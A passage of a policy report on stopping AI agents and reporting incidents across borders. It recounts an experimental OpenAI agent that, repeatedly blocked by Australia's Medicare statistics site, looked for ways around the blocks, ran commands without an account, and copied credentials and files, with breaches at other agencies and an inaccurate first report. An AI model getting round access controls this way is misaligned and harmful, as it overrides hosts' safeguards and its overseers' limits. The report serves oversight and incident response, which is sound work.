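The purchasing agent's log may include the highest price the firm would pay and quotes from rival suppliers. A supplier could invent a dispute to see them. The firm should therefore disclose only entries that carry the disputed transaction's reference, and only the fields that the complaint is about. Ezell and colleagues similarly recommend that incident reports contain redacted logs and that investigators be able to request fuller versions.

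Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs can become targets because they may contain users' inputs and sensitive details of tool calls. Companies should therefore secure the logs separately from the agents. A central archive combining the logs of hundreds of companies would be even more attractive to thieves, which is another argument against creating one.

Deleting records is the surest protection, and privacy law sometimes requires it. Deletion need not break the hash chain. In Sharif's format, a marker replaces the deleted content and preserves the links between the remaining records. Nobody can recover the content from the marker, but a company that still has a copy can prove the copy is genuine.

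A company could keep some records longer than others. It could keep the eight fields and the digests for the four years in which a customer might sue. It could delete prompts, web pages and the model's reasoning after six months, unless somebody had complained or the law required it to keep them longer, because these records are more revealing and mostly help to explain why an agent failed.

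## How could a foreign agent be stopped and an incident reported across borders?

Good logs help settle who pays for 2,000 sensors, but they don't stop an agent that is still placing orders. Someone has to notice the problem, reach a person who can shut the agent down, and warn anyone else it may have harmed. After an American company's agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, this took months, even though the two countries are close allies.

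### The Medicare breach

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026).

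The agent had trouble finding the figure. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then moved on to Services Australia's statistics website for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. In *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the site repeatedly blocked the agent, which looked for ways around the blocks. The agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account, copied internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that it reached anyone's medical records.

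Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of the timeline from emails and text messages that a minister released in November. The entry for 22 September comes from the Guardian, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

| Date in Australia | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the Medicare site. | Apparently nobody |
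| July | OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI starts to review its earlier training runs. | Nobody yet knows about Medicare |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the Medicare breach. | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for tips about security flaws. | OpenAI |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email in a daily check. | The agency's security team |
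| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate. | Two agencies |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator find out. | Senior officials |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details. | Senior officials |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach. | The public |

OpenAI took about 55 days from 18 June to notice the breach and another 29 to report it. Services Australia then took 12 days to ask for details.

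OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating so it could give the agencies a full account, but that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Despite the extra time, the first report was inaccurate. The email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the statement Gibson quotes lists credentials among what the model retrieved. The government's first account was also too reassuring. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying on 24 September that nothing had compromised the system in any way.

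OpenAI's models had also accessed systems at three other agencies. OpenAI told the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the health institute on 24 September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*. It told the health institute on the same day that Albanese went public.

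OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and says it has added monitoring and restrictions on its models' internet access. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded it had botched its handling of the incident.

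The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), similarly calls the timing and method of disclosure inadequate. It also criticises the government's procedures, which suit malicious attacks but not an incident like this one, and recommends that the government consider compulsory reporting with deadlines. McGuirk (2026) reports in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* that Albanese announced plans in November for an AI regulator and for rules that would require rapid notice of incidents such as "misaligned behavior". It is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

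### Who can stop an agent?

By the time OpenAI noticed the breach, there was presumably no agent left to stop. If someone had noticed on the night, they might have stopped the agent in any of four ways, and a different organisation may control each one.

| Means | Who controls it | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the agent | The host, such as a website or supplier | The host's own systems | The agent can go elsewhere. |
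| Revoke its credentials | The issuer, such as a registration provider | Every host that checks those credentials | An agent that needs no credentials carries on. |
| Halt it | The operator that runs the software | The agent, and any sub-agents the operator can find | The operator may not know about the problem, or may have caused it. |
| Close the account | The model provider | All the agents that use the model through that account | It also stops agents that did nothing wrong. |

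A host can block an agent immediately without asking anybody, but the block protects only that host. The health institute's access controls kept the agent out, and it went to Services Australia instead. If the American supplier blocked the sub-agent after its first order, the sub-agent could buy another 2,000 sensors from a competitor.

Revocation, the withdrawal of credentials before they expire, can stop an agent at many hosts at once. It would not have helped at Services Australia, where the agent got in without an account. In Victoria, the agents used an access key that somebody had left exposed. The health department could have cancelled that key only if it had known about the problem.

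The operator has the most complete control because it can shut down the software itself. In June OpenAI was both the operator and the model provider, so it could have stopped the agent if it had known about the problem. When an agent works across a border, the host that notices a problem and the operator that can fix it are usually different companies, so the American supplier would have to go through the Shanghai firm's named contact. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo its work. The files OpenAI's agent wrote stayed on the server after the agent had gone.

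If the operator is dishonest or doesn't answer, the model provider is the best fallback, since an agent can't work without its model. But this fallback doesn't exist for open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines. The developer has no account to close, usually doesn't know who is running the model, and can't recall existing copies even if it takes down the download page.

Many popular open-weight models are Chinese, so China would often be unable to help in this way. If an agent running on Alibaba's Qwen attacked an American bank from a rented server in Virginia, Alibaba could not stop it. The company that owned the server could shut the server down, which makes cloud companies a useful substitute for model providers. If the attacker owned the server, the bank would have to rely on its own blocks and the police.

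Foreign stop requests can also do harm. A competitor could invent a complaint to get the Shanghai firm's agents shut down on a busy day. A contact that can't quickly check a complaint should usually pause the agent briefly instead of revoking its identity. The Chinese series already lets a registration provider suspend an identity and later reactivate it. An hour's pause would matter very little for a purchasing agent but could be dangerous for an agent that manages a hospital's oxygen supply, so the operator of such an agent should agree in advance on what others may pause and who takes over.

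### How many actions does a delay allow?

Revocation may not take effect immediately. To save time, many hosts check only that a credential's signature is valid and that its expiry time hasn't passed. They don't ask the issuer whether it has withdrawn the credential, so the agent can keep using it until it expires. The number of further actions is at most

N = r × L

where r is the number of actions per second and L is the credential's remaining life in seconds.

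An agent that takes two actions a second can take 7,200 more before a credential with 60 minutes left expires, or 600 more if the credential has 5 minutes left. If the revocation comes at a random point in the credential's life, the averages are half as large. The sample token in the OAuth draft from Alibaba, Cisco and Okta lasts about 13 and a half hours, long enough for about 97,000 actions.

Short-lived credentials have drawbacks too. An agent that runs continuously has to renew a 5-minute credential 288 times a day, compared with 24 times for a 60-minute one. Software can do this easily, but each renewal requires a connection to the issuer. If a national filter or a power cut broke that connection, even properly functioning agents with 5-minute credentials would stop working within five minutes.

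Instead, the supplier could accept a one-hour credential from an agent reading the catalogue, but check with the Chinese issuer before accepting an order. A revoked agent could then keep reading for up to an hour but couldn't buy anything. But the issuer would learn about every order.

Waiting for a person to respond usually delays stopping an agent much longer than waiting for its credentials to expire. OpenAI's email sat in the Services Australia inbox for about 35 and a half hours before anyone read it. At two actions a second, an agent could take about 255,600 actions in that time. Shortening its credentials' lifetime from 60 minutes to 5 would prevent at most 6,600 actions. Two stacks would gain much more from a contact point with someone always on duty than from shorter-lived credentials.

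### What counts as an incident, and who has to report it?

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies currently decide how, when and what to report when an AI system breaks out. Several laws do set deadlines, but for different events and different companies.

| Rules | Reportable events | Who reports | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights. A voluntary code adds serious cybersecurity breaches. | The model provider | "Without undue delay". The code sets 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for deaths and 15 for most others. | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
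| EU, high-risk systems | The same harms, without the code's addition | The system's provider | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure | With the high-risk rules, in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| China, cybersecurity incidents | Incidents above set thresholds, such as direct losses of more than 5 million yuan | The operator of the affected network | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most companies | November 2025 |
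| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, death or injury from loss of control or from stolen model weights, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer | The developer of a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Broadly the same as California | The developer of a frontier model | 72 hours | January 2027 |

GCSP describes the Californian law as covering theft of model weights and loss of control, but neither is reportable on those grounds unless someone dies or is injured. The Medicare breach would not have qualified, because it hurt nobody and there is no sign that the model deceived OpenAI.

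China handles AI incidents mostly under its general cybersecurity rules. It also has national guidelines that set severity levels for these incidents and a four-phase response, which Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* presents as a model for Australia.

To see how the rules differ, imagine a German company's agent, built on a leading American model, breaks into the ordering system of a factory in Suzhou. The factory loses 6 million yuan (less than $1 million), and nobody is hurt.

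- **China:** The factory has to report the incident within four hours, because the loss is above 5 million yuan.
- **EU:** If the American model provider has signed the code, it should probably report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of finding out.
- **California and New York:** Nobody has to report anything. There were no injuries, and the loss is far below the $1 billion at which damage counts as catastrophic in California.

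The victim would report to Chinese officials and the model provider to European officials, so the two sides might not realise that their reports describe the same event. A shared incident number would help officials match them. Under all five sets of rules, reports go to a public authority, so a foreign victim that hadn't noticed the attack might never hear about it.

Deadlines also start only when a company learns of an incident. GCSP favours a standard window of about 72 hours. A deadline that long, counted from 12 August, would have brought Australia's warning forward by 26 days. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 55 days OpenAI took to notice the breach.

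GCSP's proposed definition of a critical incident includes behaviour "outside intended limits". This would have covered the Medicare breach, but it might also cover an agent buying 1,800 surplus sensors. If companies had to report every agent that bought too much, officials would struggle to find the warnings that mattered. A shared definition therefore needs to require a minimum level of harm or a sign that the problem could spread, such as an agent getting around another organisation's access controls.

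### The channel between Washington and Beijing

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Their governments described it in slightly different terms.

The White House fact sheet announced a dialogue between the US and China "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*) and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and the fact sheet said both leaders had agreed to use it.

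Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) kept the older name and reported a dialogue on artificial intelligence and a "communication channel for AI-related incidents". The Chinese foreign ministry's statement, which *China and the US agree* (Wu, 2026) describes as only a page long, also announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

The difference in names may not matter, since the Americans use "SI" for AI in general. But if an American official later took "SI" to mean only the most advanced systems, the Chinese version of the agreement would cover an ordinary purchasing agent and the American version would not.

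Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a third description on 10 November (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He described a direct channel through which the United States and China would alert each other to serious incidents. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected Trump and Xi to advance it in Shenzhen, where they planned to meet around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. The topics would include testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them.

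The best measure of progress in Shenzhen is whether the two sides settled three things that the September statements and Bessent's reported remarks left open.

Stan points out that the fact sheet does not define an incident. Before the summit, the United States proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, a much higher threshold than "AI-related". The Medicare breach would probably not meet it.

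A warning from an American company to a Chinese victim might have to pass through both governments, so each would need a duty officer who could reach its own companies quickly. An inbox that someone checks once a day would be too slow. Even after Services Australia had read OpenAI's email, the news took eight more days to reach the prime minister's office.

**The duty to answer.** A channel for reporting AI incidents between countries could require each side to confirm a warning within an hour, for example, even if a full answer took days. Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the channel to a Cold War "red telephone", but neither side has to answer a telephone. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the US defence secretary's request to speak to its defence minister.

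A channel between governments suits rare and serious events. The Shanghai firm's order would not justify using it, and officials would probably not act fast enough to help. Everyday problems are better taken to companies' named contacts or to the computer emergency response teams that already handle security incidents.

### Would anyone send a warning, or believe one?

Governments might hesitate to tell a rival that their country's agents are out of control. A useful warning can also reveal a security flaw. OpenAI had to tell Services Australia how its model got in so the agency could fix the problem, but anyone else who read the explanation could try the same method on similar servers.

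This worry is reasonable on both sides. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report security flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and Western researchers suspect that Chinese intelligence agencies see some of those reports. American intelligence agencies keep some flaws secret for their own use.

Most of a warning can leave out the method, however. The other government needs to know which agent is involved, what it did, when it started and how to recognise it. The sender can give the technical details only to the victim and the maker of the flawed software. The sender would still reveal that it had lost control of an agent, but the victim may find that out anyway.

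Companies have their own reasons to stay quiet. OpenAI's disclosure led to a parliamentary hearing, a possible criminal inquiry and plans for a new regulator. Another company might decide to say nothing and hope nobody noticed. Compulsory reporting would help only if the penalty for hiding an incident were much larger than the penalty for admitting one. A government could also reduce the penalty for companies that reported incidents quickly, though it would have to avoid excusing serious negligence.

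The harder problem may be getting the other country to believe the report. When Albanese announced the Medicare breach, a journalist asked whether a state was behind it, even though the agent belonged to a company from an allied country. If a Chinese agent broke into an American power company, many officials would assume that China's claim that the agent went rogue was a cover story. They might be right, because a government that expected the victim to discover its spying could send a false warning first.

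A warning is more believable if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything and includes evidence the victim can check, such as log entries that match the victim's own. It is also more believable if the sender has already shut the agent down, since a spy would be reluctant to give up access that still worked. An explanation that arrives 84 days later, or only after the victim has complained, looks much more like an excuse.

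Early warnings will contain mistakes, as OpenAI's first email did even after a month's investigation. If recipients took each mistake for a lie, companies would wait to report until they were certain. The two sides could reduce this problem by marking first reports as preliminary, stating how confident the sender is in each fact, and setting a date for a correction.

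## How has the internet enforced shared safeguards without a common authority?

A company that receives a foreign stop request, or a government that receives a warning it doubts, needs a reason to act on it. No court or regulator has authority over the whole internet, yet some safeguards have worked for years between countries that distrust each other. Web certificates, routing records, emergency response teams and cross-border evidence requests all rely on parties acting without a common authority to compel them, and the results have been very different.

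### Web certificates

When a browser opens a bank's website, it has to check that the server belongs to the bank. The website presents a certificate from a certificate authority (usually a company), and the browser accepts it only if that authority is in its root store, a built-in list of authorities it trusts. Most authorities on the list can issue certificates for any website, so one careless authority can put users of any site at risk.

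The Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar was careless. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed what happened for the Dutch government. An intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but it missed one for Google's sites. In August somebody used that certificate to intercept the Google traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran. The public found out about the intrusion on 28 August, 40 days after DigiNotar did. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises the company for not immediately telling its customers or the government.

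The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others, because the intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's logs. The company had kept those logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled.

Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted certificate authorities within days, and the company went bankrupt in September. Many Dutch government websites used its certificates, so Microsoft delayed the update in the Netherlands by a week at the government's request. The government took over DigiNotar's operations but could not make browsers trust the company.

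Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, which makes false certificates easier to find. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, describes the process:

1. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a draft to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate, typically within 24 hours.
3. The authority usually puts the timestamps in the finished certificate.
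4. The browser rejects a certificate that doesn't have enough of them. Chrome, Firefox and Safari require at least two.
5. Website owners, or companies they hire, search the logs for certificates that nobody asked for.

The logs are Merkle trees, so anyone can check that nobody has deleted an entry. Chrome has required logging since 2018, according to *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit, Hölzmer and colleagues, 2025), and authorities now issue tens of millions of certificates a day. The logs helped expose false certificates from Symantec, an American company that was then one of the largest authorities, and browser makers later stopped trusting it.

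Logging doesn't stop anyone from issuing a false certificate, and it helps only if somebody checks the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. All 12 were in the public logs. Cloudflare runs a service that monitors for unauthorized certificates, but Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the service did not send alerts for numerical addresses and produced too many other alerts for staff to review. Outsiders found the certificates. Microsoft had trusted Fina, although Chrome, Apple and Mozilla never had.

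A dishonest log operator could also promise to add a certificate and never do it. Browsers don't check, because looking up a certificate in a log would reveal which website the user is visiting. Treitz shows that the basic system can identify the culprit only if the log operator is honest. Google addresses this by collecting timestamps from some Chrome users who have opted in and checking them against the logs, but only Google does this.

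### The removal of CNNIC

In March 2015 Google discovered false certificates for several of its own sites, issued by an Egyptian company, MCS Holdings. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) had given MCS the power to issue certificates for any website. CNNIC, which China's internet regulator oversees, is also the national registry that now holds agents' addresses in He and colleagues' tracing system. MCS had put the certificate that let it issue others in a firewall that intercepts encrypted traffic. *Maintaining digital certificate security* (Langley, 2015) reports that neither Google nor CNNIC believed anyone had used the false certificates outside MCS's test network.

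Google announced on 1 April, 12 days after the discovery, that its products would stop recognising CNNIC. Mozilla's *Distrusting New CNNIC Certificates* (2015) followed a day later. Mozilla rejected only certificates dated 1 April or later so that existing websites would keep working. CNNIC called Google's decision "unacceptable and unintelligible", but it had no court to appeal to. Under its own policy, Mozilla can remove a certificate authority "at its sole discretion". CNNIC would have to log all its certificates publicly before it could return to Chrome.

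Mozilla's *The MCS Incident and Its Consequences for CNNIC* (2015) compares the case with three earlier ones, which helps in judging whether the outcome was fair. The American company Trustwave knowingly sold certificates for interception and remained trusted. The Turkish authority TurkTrust made a mistake and had to wait about five months for an approval. The French government's authority intercepted traffic in 2013, and Mozilla restricted it to French domains such as .fr.

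Mozilla considered CNNIC's conduct worse because CNNIC had acted deliberately and broken its own published rules. CNNIC had also told Mozilla in 2012 that it never gave such certificates to outsiders. The comparison with Trustwave is weaker because that case came before Mozilla's clear warning to all authorities. But the French case came after the warning, and Mozilla could presumably have limited CNNIC to .cn in the same way. The suspicion of a double standard is therefore reasonable, even if the decision to act was sound.

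Apple and Microsoft still trusted CNNIC in mid-April, according to Sophos' *TLS certificate blunder revisited* (2015). But a website needs to work in every popular browser, so rejection by Chrome and Firefox was enough to make CNNIC's certificates a poor choice.

### When sanctions reached the certificates

Russia's experience in 2026 is a warning about using this power for other purposes. In June the certificate authority GlobalSign began revoking sanctioned Russian companies' certificates. Sources told the newspaper RBC they thought 15,000 to 20,000 domains were at risk, according to Meduza's *‘It’s safe, and it won’t affect your device’* (2026). The Russian technology site CNews reported in November that foreign authorities had revoked 10,974 certificates since July. Kommersant's *Отзывы SSL-сертификатов распространились на сайты российских компаний в СНГ* (2026) counted another 220 on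 Russian companies' domains in eight neighbouring countries.

Mediazona's *HTTPState* (2026) describes how the large banks moved from GlobalSign to HARICA, a Greek academic authority. HARICA at first refused to revoke their certificates, arguing that it only confirmed who controlled a domain and was not competent to decide who was under sanctions, but by late July the certificates were apparently gone. The banks moved to the Chinese authority TrustAsia, and within days seven of them began using certificates from Russia's digital ministry.

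No major browser trusts the ministry's certificate by default, so the ministry asks people to install it themselves. Their devices will then accept certificates the ministry issues for any website, including Gmail. Because the state already controls equipment that carries their traffic, it could use those certificates to impersonate websites and read what people send. Kazakhstan tried something similar in 2019, and Apple, Google and Mozilla blocked its certificate.

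The sanctions may have been justified, but enforcing them through certificates pushed bank customers towards a system that makes spying on them easier. Enforcing sanctions this way also makes the promise of neutral treatment less believable to China. A Chinese company deciding whether to rely on an American list of trusted agent registries would have good reason to ask whether a future sanctions order could remove it.

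### Routing records

The internet's tens of thousands of networks announce to each other which addresses they can reach, and for decades they mostly accepted these announcements without checking them. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube in Pakistan by announcing a false route to YouTube's addresses. The announcement spread abroad through a carrier in Hong Kong, and much of the world could not reach YouTube for about two hours.

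The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets the holder of a block of addresses sign a record of which network may announce it. The five regional registries that allocate addresses vouch for the holders' keys. Any network can download the records and compare them with the announcements it receives. An announcement is valid if it matches a record, invalid if it contradicts one, and unknown if no record covers it. Networks that filter announcements drop the invalid ones and accept the rest.

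The registries began to offer this service around 2011, but signed records did not cover half of all routes for the older type of internet address until May 2024, according to NIST's monitor. Uptake was slow largely because much of the benefit went to others. In a hypothetical example, 100 companies each lose $20,000 a year to false routes, and a network that carries 1% of the traffic can filter out those routes for $5,000 a year. The filter saves each company $200 a year, or $20,000 in total. That is four times what the filter costs, but the network that pays for it saves almost nothing.

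Signing a record had a similar problem. If a share f of traffic passes through networks that filter, signing saves a company with expected losses L roughly

f × L

If a company stands to lose $20,000, spending $1,000 to sign its records pays off only if signing prevents more than 5% of that loss. Few companies had a reason to sign while few networks filtered, which left networks with few records to check and little reason to filter.

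Large carriers broke this deadlock. AT&T began dropping invalid routes from other networks in 2019, and most of the biggest carriers followed over the next few years. Their customers got some protection without doing anything, and companies that signed their routes benefited immediately. Doug Madory of the monitoring company Kentik estimated in 2022 that filtering cut the spread of invalid routes by half to two-thirds.

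Networks that join the Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), which began in 2014, publicly promise to filter false announcements from their customers, keep their contact details current and publish the routes they intend to announce. More than 1,000 networks have joined, a small share of the total, though they include some very large ones. Measurements published in 2022 showed that members followed good practice more often than similar networks, but that some did not fully keep their promises. MANRS can expel a member that breaks its promises, which would damage the member's reputation somewhat but not cut off its internet connection.

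The signed records also show only where a route may start, not the path it takes, so a careful attacker can still forge the path. In January 2024 an intruder got into Orange Spain's account at its registry and published false records that made the company's genuine routes look invalid. Other networks' filters dropped those routes, and many customers lost service for hours. A shared list of revoked agents would carry the same danger, because anyone who could add an honest company's agents to it could stop them everywhere at once.

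### Emergency teams and vulnerability numbers

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disabled thousands of computers, and administrators struggled to find out whom to call. Since 1990 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) has connected the emergency teams that companies and governments set up after the worm. It has more than 700 members in over 100 countries. Existing members sponsor new ones, so a Brazilian bank's team knows that somebody has vouched for a Japanese team it has never spoken to.

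FIRST also maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that set how far a recipient may share a warning. Red limits it to the people who received it, amber to their organisation and the clients who need it, and green to the wider security community, while clear allows sharing with anyone. The labels have no legal force, but a team that ignores them will probably stop receiving warnings.

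Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each publicly known security flaw a number, so that two companies know they are discussing the same one. More than 400 organisations can assign numbers, including Alibaba and Huawei, and they issued about 40,000 in 2024. Assigning a number involves no judgement about who is to blame, which is probably one reason rivals all use the system.

Politics has damaged both systems. FIRST suspended Huawei in 2019 because of US export rules, and suspended Russian and Belarusian teams in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. CVE depends on US government funding, and in April 2025 its operator, the non-profit MITRE, warned that its contract was about to expire. The government extended the contract at the last moment. The EU opened its own vulnerability database the following month, and some of CVE's board members set up a foundation that could take over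 the programme.

China's 2021 rule strains the system in another way. Besides requiring reports to the industry ministry, it forbids people to disclose unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business privately reported a very serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, to its American maintainers, as security researchers everywhere would expect. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told it promptly. A Chinese contact that received a complaint about an agent could likewise have to choose between first warning the people who need to know and first telling officials.

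### Requests for evidence

Police who trace an attack to a foreign server may find that its owner has deleted the records before a formal request arrives. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, addresses this by separating the preservation of data from its disclosure. Each member country keeps a contact available around the clock who can have data preserved quickly, for at least 60 days, while the authorities go through the slower legal process of deciding whether to hand it over.

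About 80 countries have joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, including the United States and most of Europe. Its process for freezing data held in another country works far better than its process for getting that data disclosed. The convention's own committee found in 2014 that full requests for data commonly took 6 to 24 months. Nobody can punish a country that answers slowly, and China and Russia have never joined. Russia objects in particular to a clause that lets investigators collect some data abroad without asking the other government, as long as whoever lawfully controls the data consents.

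Russia pushed instead for a United Nations convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. More than 60 countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, including China, Russia and many European states. The United States did not sign there. The convention, which also provides for round-the-clock contacts, needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

Human rights groups and many technology companies opposed the treaty, mostly because of its scope. Countries can use it to request electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Some governments punish same-sex relationships or criticism of officials that severely. Critics also fear that the treaty leaves privacy safeguards largely to national law and could expose security researchers to prosecution. Supporters point out that a country may refuse a request if it believes the purpose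 is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or sex. This protects people only if the country receiving the request is willing to refuse, so two repressive governments could still help each other.

### Would the same conditions hold for agents?

Narrow scope has helped rivals cooperate. A certificate links a key to a web address, and a routing record lists which network may announce a block of IP addresses. Neither requires China and the United States to agree on what a website may publish. The UN convention covers much more, so it attracted more signatures from authoritarian governments and much more opposition.

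For agents, a statement that a particular contact is responsible for an identifier would be narrow enough, as would a stop request that includes the identifier, the act and the time. A certificate that an agent is "safe" would be too broad, because the two governments would disagree about what the word covers, and no seller could tell from the certificate what had been tested.

**Checks that anyone can run** are harder to transfer. Anyone can verify a signature, and a public log of contacts' keys would work much like Certificate Transparency. If someone created a false key in the Shanghai firm's name, the firm could find it in the log. The log should contain only keys and their withdrawals, since a public list of orders would reveal who buys what from whom.

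But outsiders can't easily check whether a contact gave an honest answer or whether an operator stopped an agent. They can measure how quickly contacts reply, and could send harmless test requests to find which ones never do. A supplier can also see whether the orders stop. These checks would catch neglect much more reliably than lies.

The third condition, **a party able to refuse service**, matters most. Browsers and large carriers changed other companies' behaviour because those companies needed them. MANRS has less of this influence, and the Budapest Convention has almost none.

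Refusal also works best if innocent customers can switch to another provider. A website that used CNNIC could buy a certificate from another authority, so browser makers could remove CNNIC without shutting out Chinese websites. The sanctioned Russian banks had no other provider left, so they turned to the state. If the United States refused every Chinese agent registry, Chinese companies would likewise have no reason to improve their registries and a strong reason to build a separate system. Refusing only a registry that ignored complaints, while accepting its competitors, would put pressure on that registry.

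Networks that filter routes using RPKI still accept routes whose status is unknown, so the first companies to filter did not lose access to most of the internet. Sellers could similarly accept unregistered agents, and refuse only those whose credentials are false or whose contacts have a record of not answering.

### Who could play the browser's part?

Several kinds of company could refuse agents, but none has quite the position that browser makers have.

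| Candidate | What it could refuse | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of software that checks agents' credentials | A place on the default list of registries and contacts | No such product is popular enough yet in both countries. |
| Payment companies | Payments from agents whose contact ignores complaints | They can't prevent harm that involves no payment. |
| Marketplaces and other large platforms | Access to their customers | They often compete with the agents they would be judging. |
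| Cloud companies | The machines an agent runs on | They see little of what an agent does and could shut down innocent services with it. |
| Model providers | The account an agent uses | They have no hold over copies of open-weight models. |

The closest equivalent to a browser is the software that checks credentials. The American supplier's ordering system might come with a default list of contacts, as a browser comes with a list of certificate authorities. If the Shanghai firm's contact kept ignoring complaints, the software's maker could drop it from the list, which would hurt the contact far more than one supplier's refusal. A Chinese software company could do the same to a negligent American contact. Neither country would need to control the other's list, and each would have something the other's companies wanted.

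Payment companies would be a useful backup because they already investigate fraud and block customers. They could more easily stop an order for sensors than an agent that breaks into a website.

Developers should not simply copy one company's list of trusted certificate logs. Some applications borrowed Chrome's list, and several broke badly when Google changed it. Google's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome’s CT Log Lists* now forbids other applications from using the list this way.

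### Is that much private power acceptable?

The best argument for enforcement by browser makers is speed. Google and Mozilla acted against CNNIC within two weeks, while a treaty request for evidence can take two years. Browser makers also publish their reasons, usually leave existing certificates alone, and let organisations override the decision on their own machines. In August 2025, Chrome stopped trusting new certificates from Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock after what Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) called a pattern of compliance failures, but companies could still choose to accept them.

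Still, a handful of mostly American companies hold this power, and nobody elected them. Google makes the most popular browser, runs a certificate authority and some of the logs, and audits the logs. Customers also have to deal with a certificate authority's mistakes. In July 2026 HARICA had to revoke nearly four months' worth of server certificates from a service for universities and research institutes because HARICA had broken its own certificate policy. *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026), from the Czech academic network CESNET, told administrators to replace the certificates by 25 July, including those they had just replaced after an earlier incident.

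The EU has tried to take back some of this power from browser makers. Article 45 of its revised digital identity law requires browsers to recognise certificates from authorities that European governments supervise and to display the verified name of a website's owner. In 2023, more than 500 scientists signed an open letter against a draft, and browser makers warned that governments could force them to trust an unsafe authority. Dikshit and colleagues conclude that many of the claimed risks and benefits depend on how the law works in practice. The detailed rules in *eIDAS* apply from January 2027.

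One technical option under the European rules would suit agents well. It uses an ordinary certificate to secure the connection and a separate government-supervised certificate to identify the owner. A browser can then show the owner's legal name without letting the authority that checked it vouch for connections. Similarly, a Chinese registry could confirm who owns a purchasing agent without gaining power over the supplier's other connections.

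The risk of abuse is greater with agents because the companies best placed to refuse them often sell rival agents. Amazon might gain a great deal by removing a competitor's shopping assistant, while a browser maker rarely gains much by removing a certificate authority. Private refusal seems acceptable if it applies to negligent registries and contacts, follows published rules, and comes with evidence that outsiders can check. It would be much harder to defend letting companies decide which individual agents may do business. Sellers should also be able to overrule the default list, and the company that maintains it should not run its own registry.

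## Who could set a shared baseline for agents, and would rival governments accept it?

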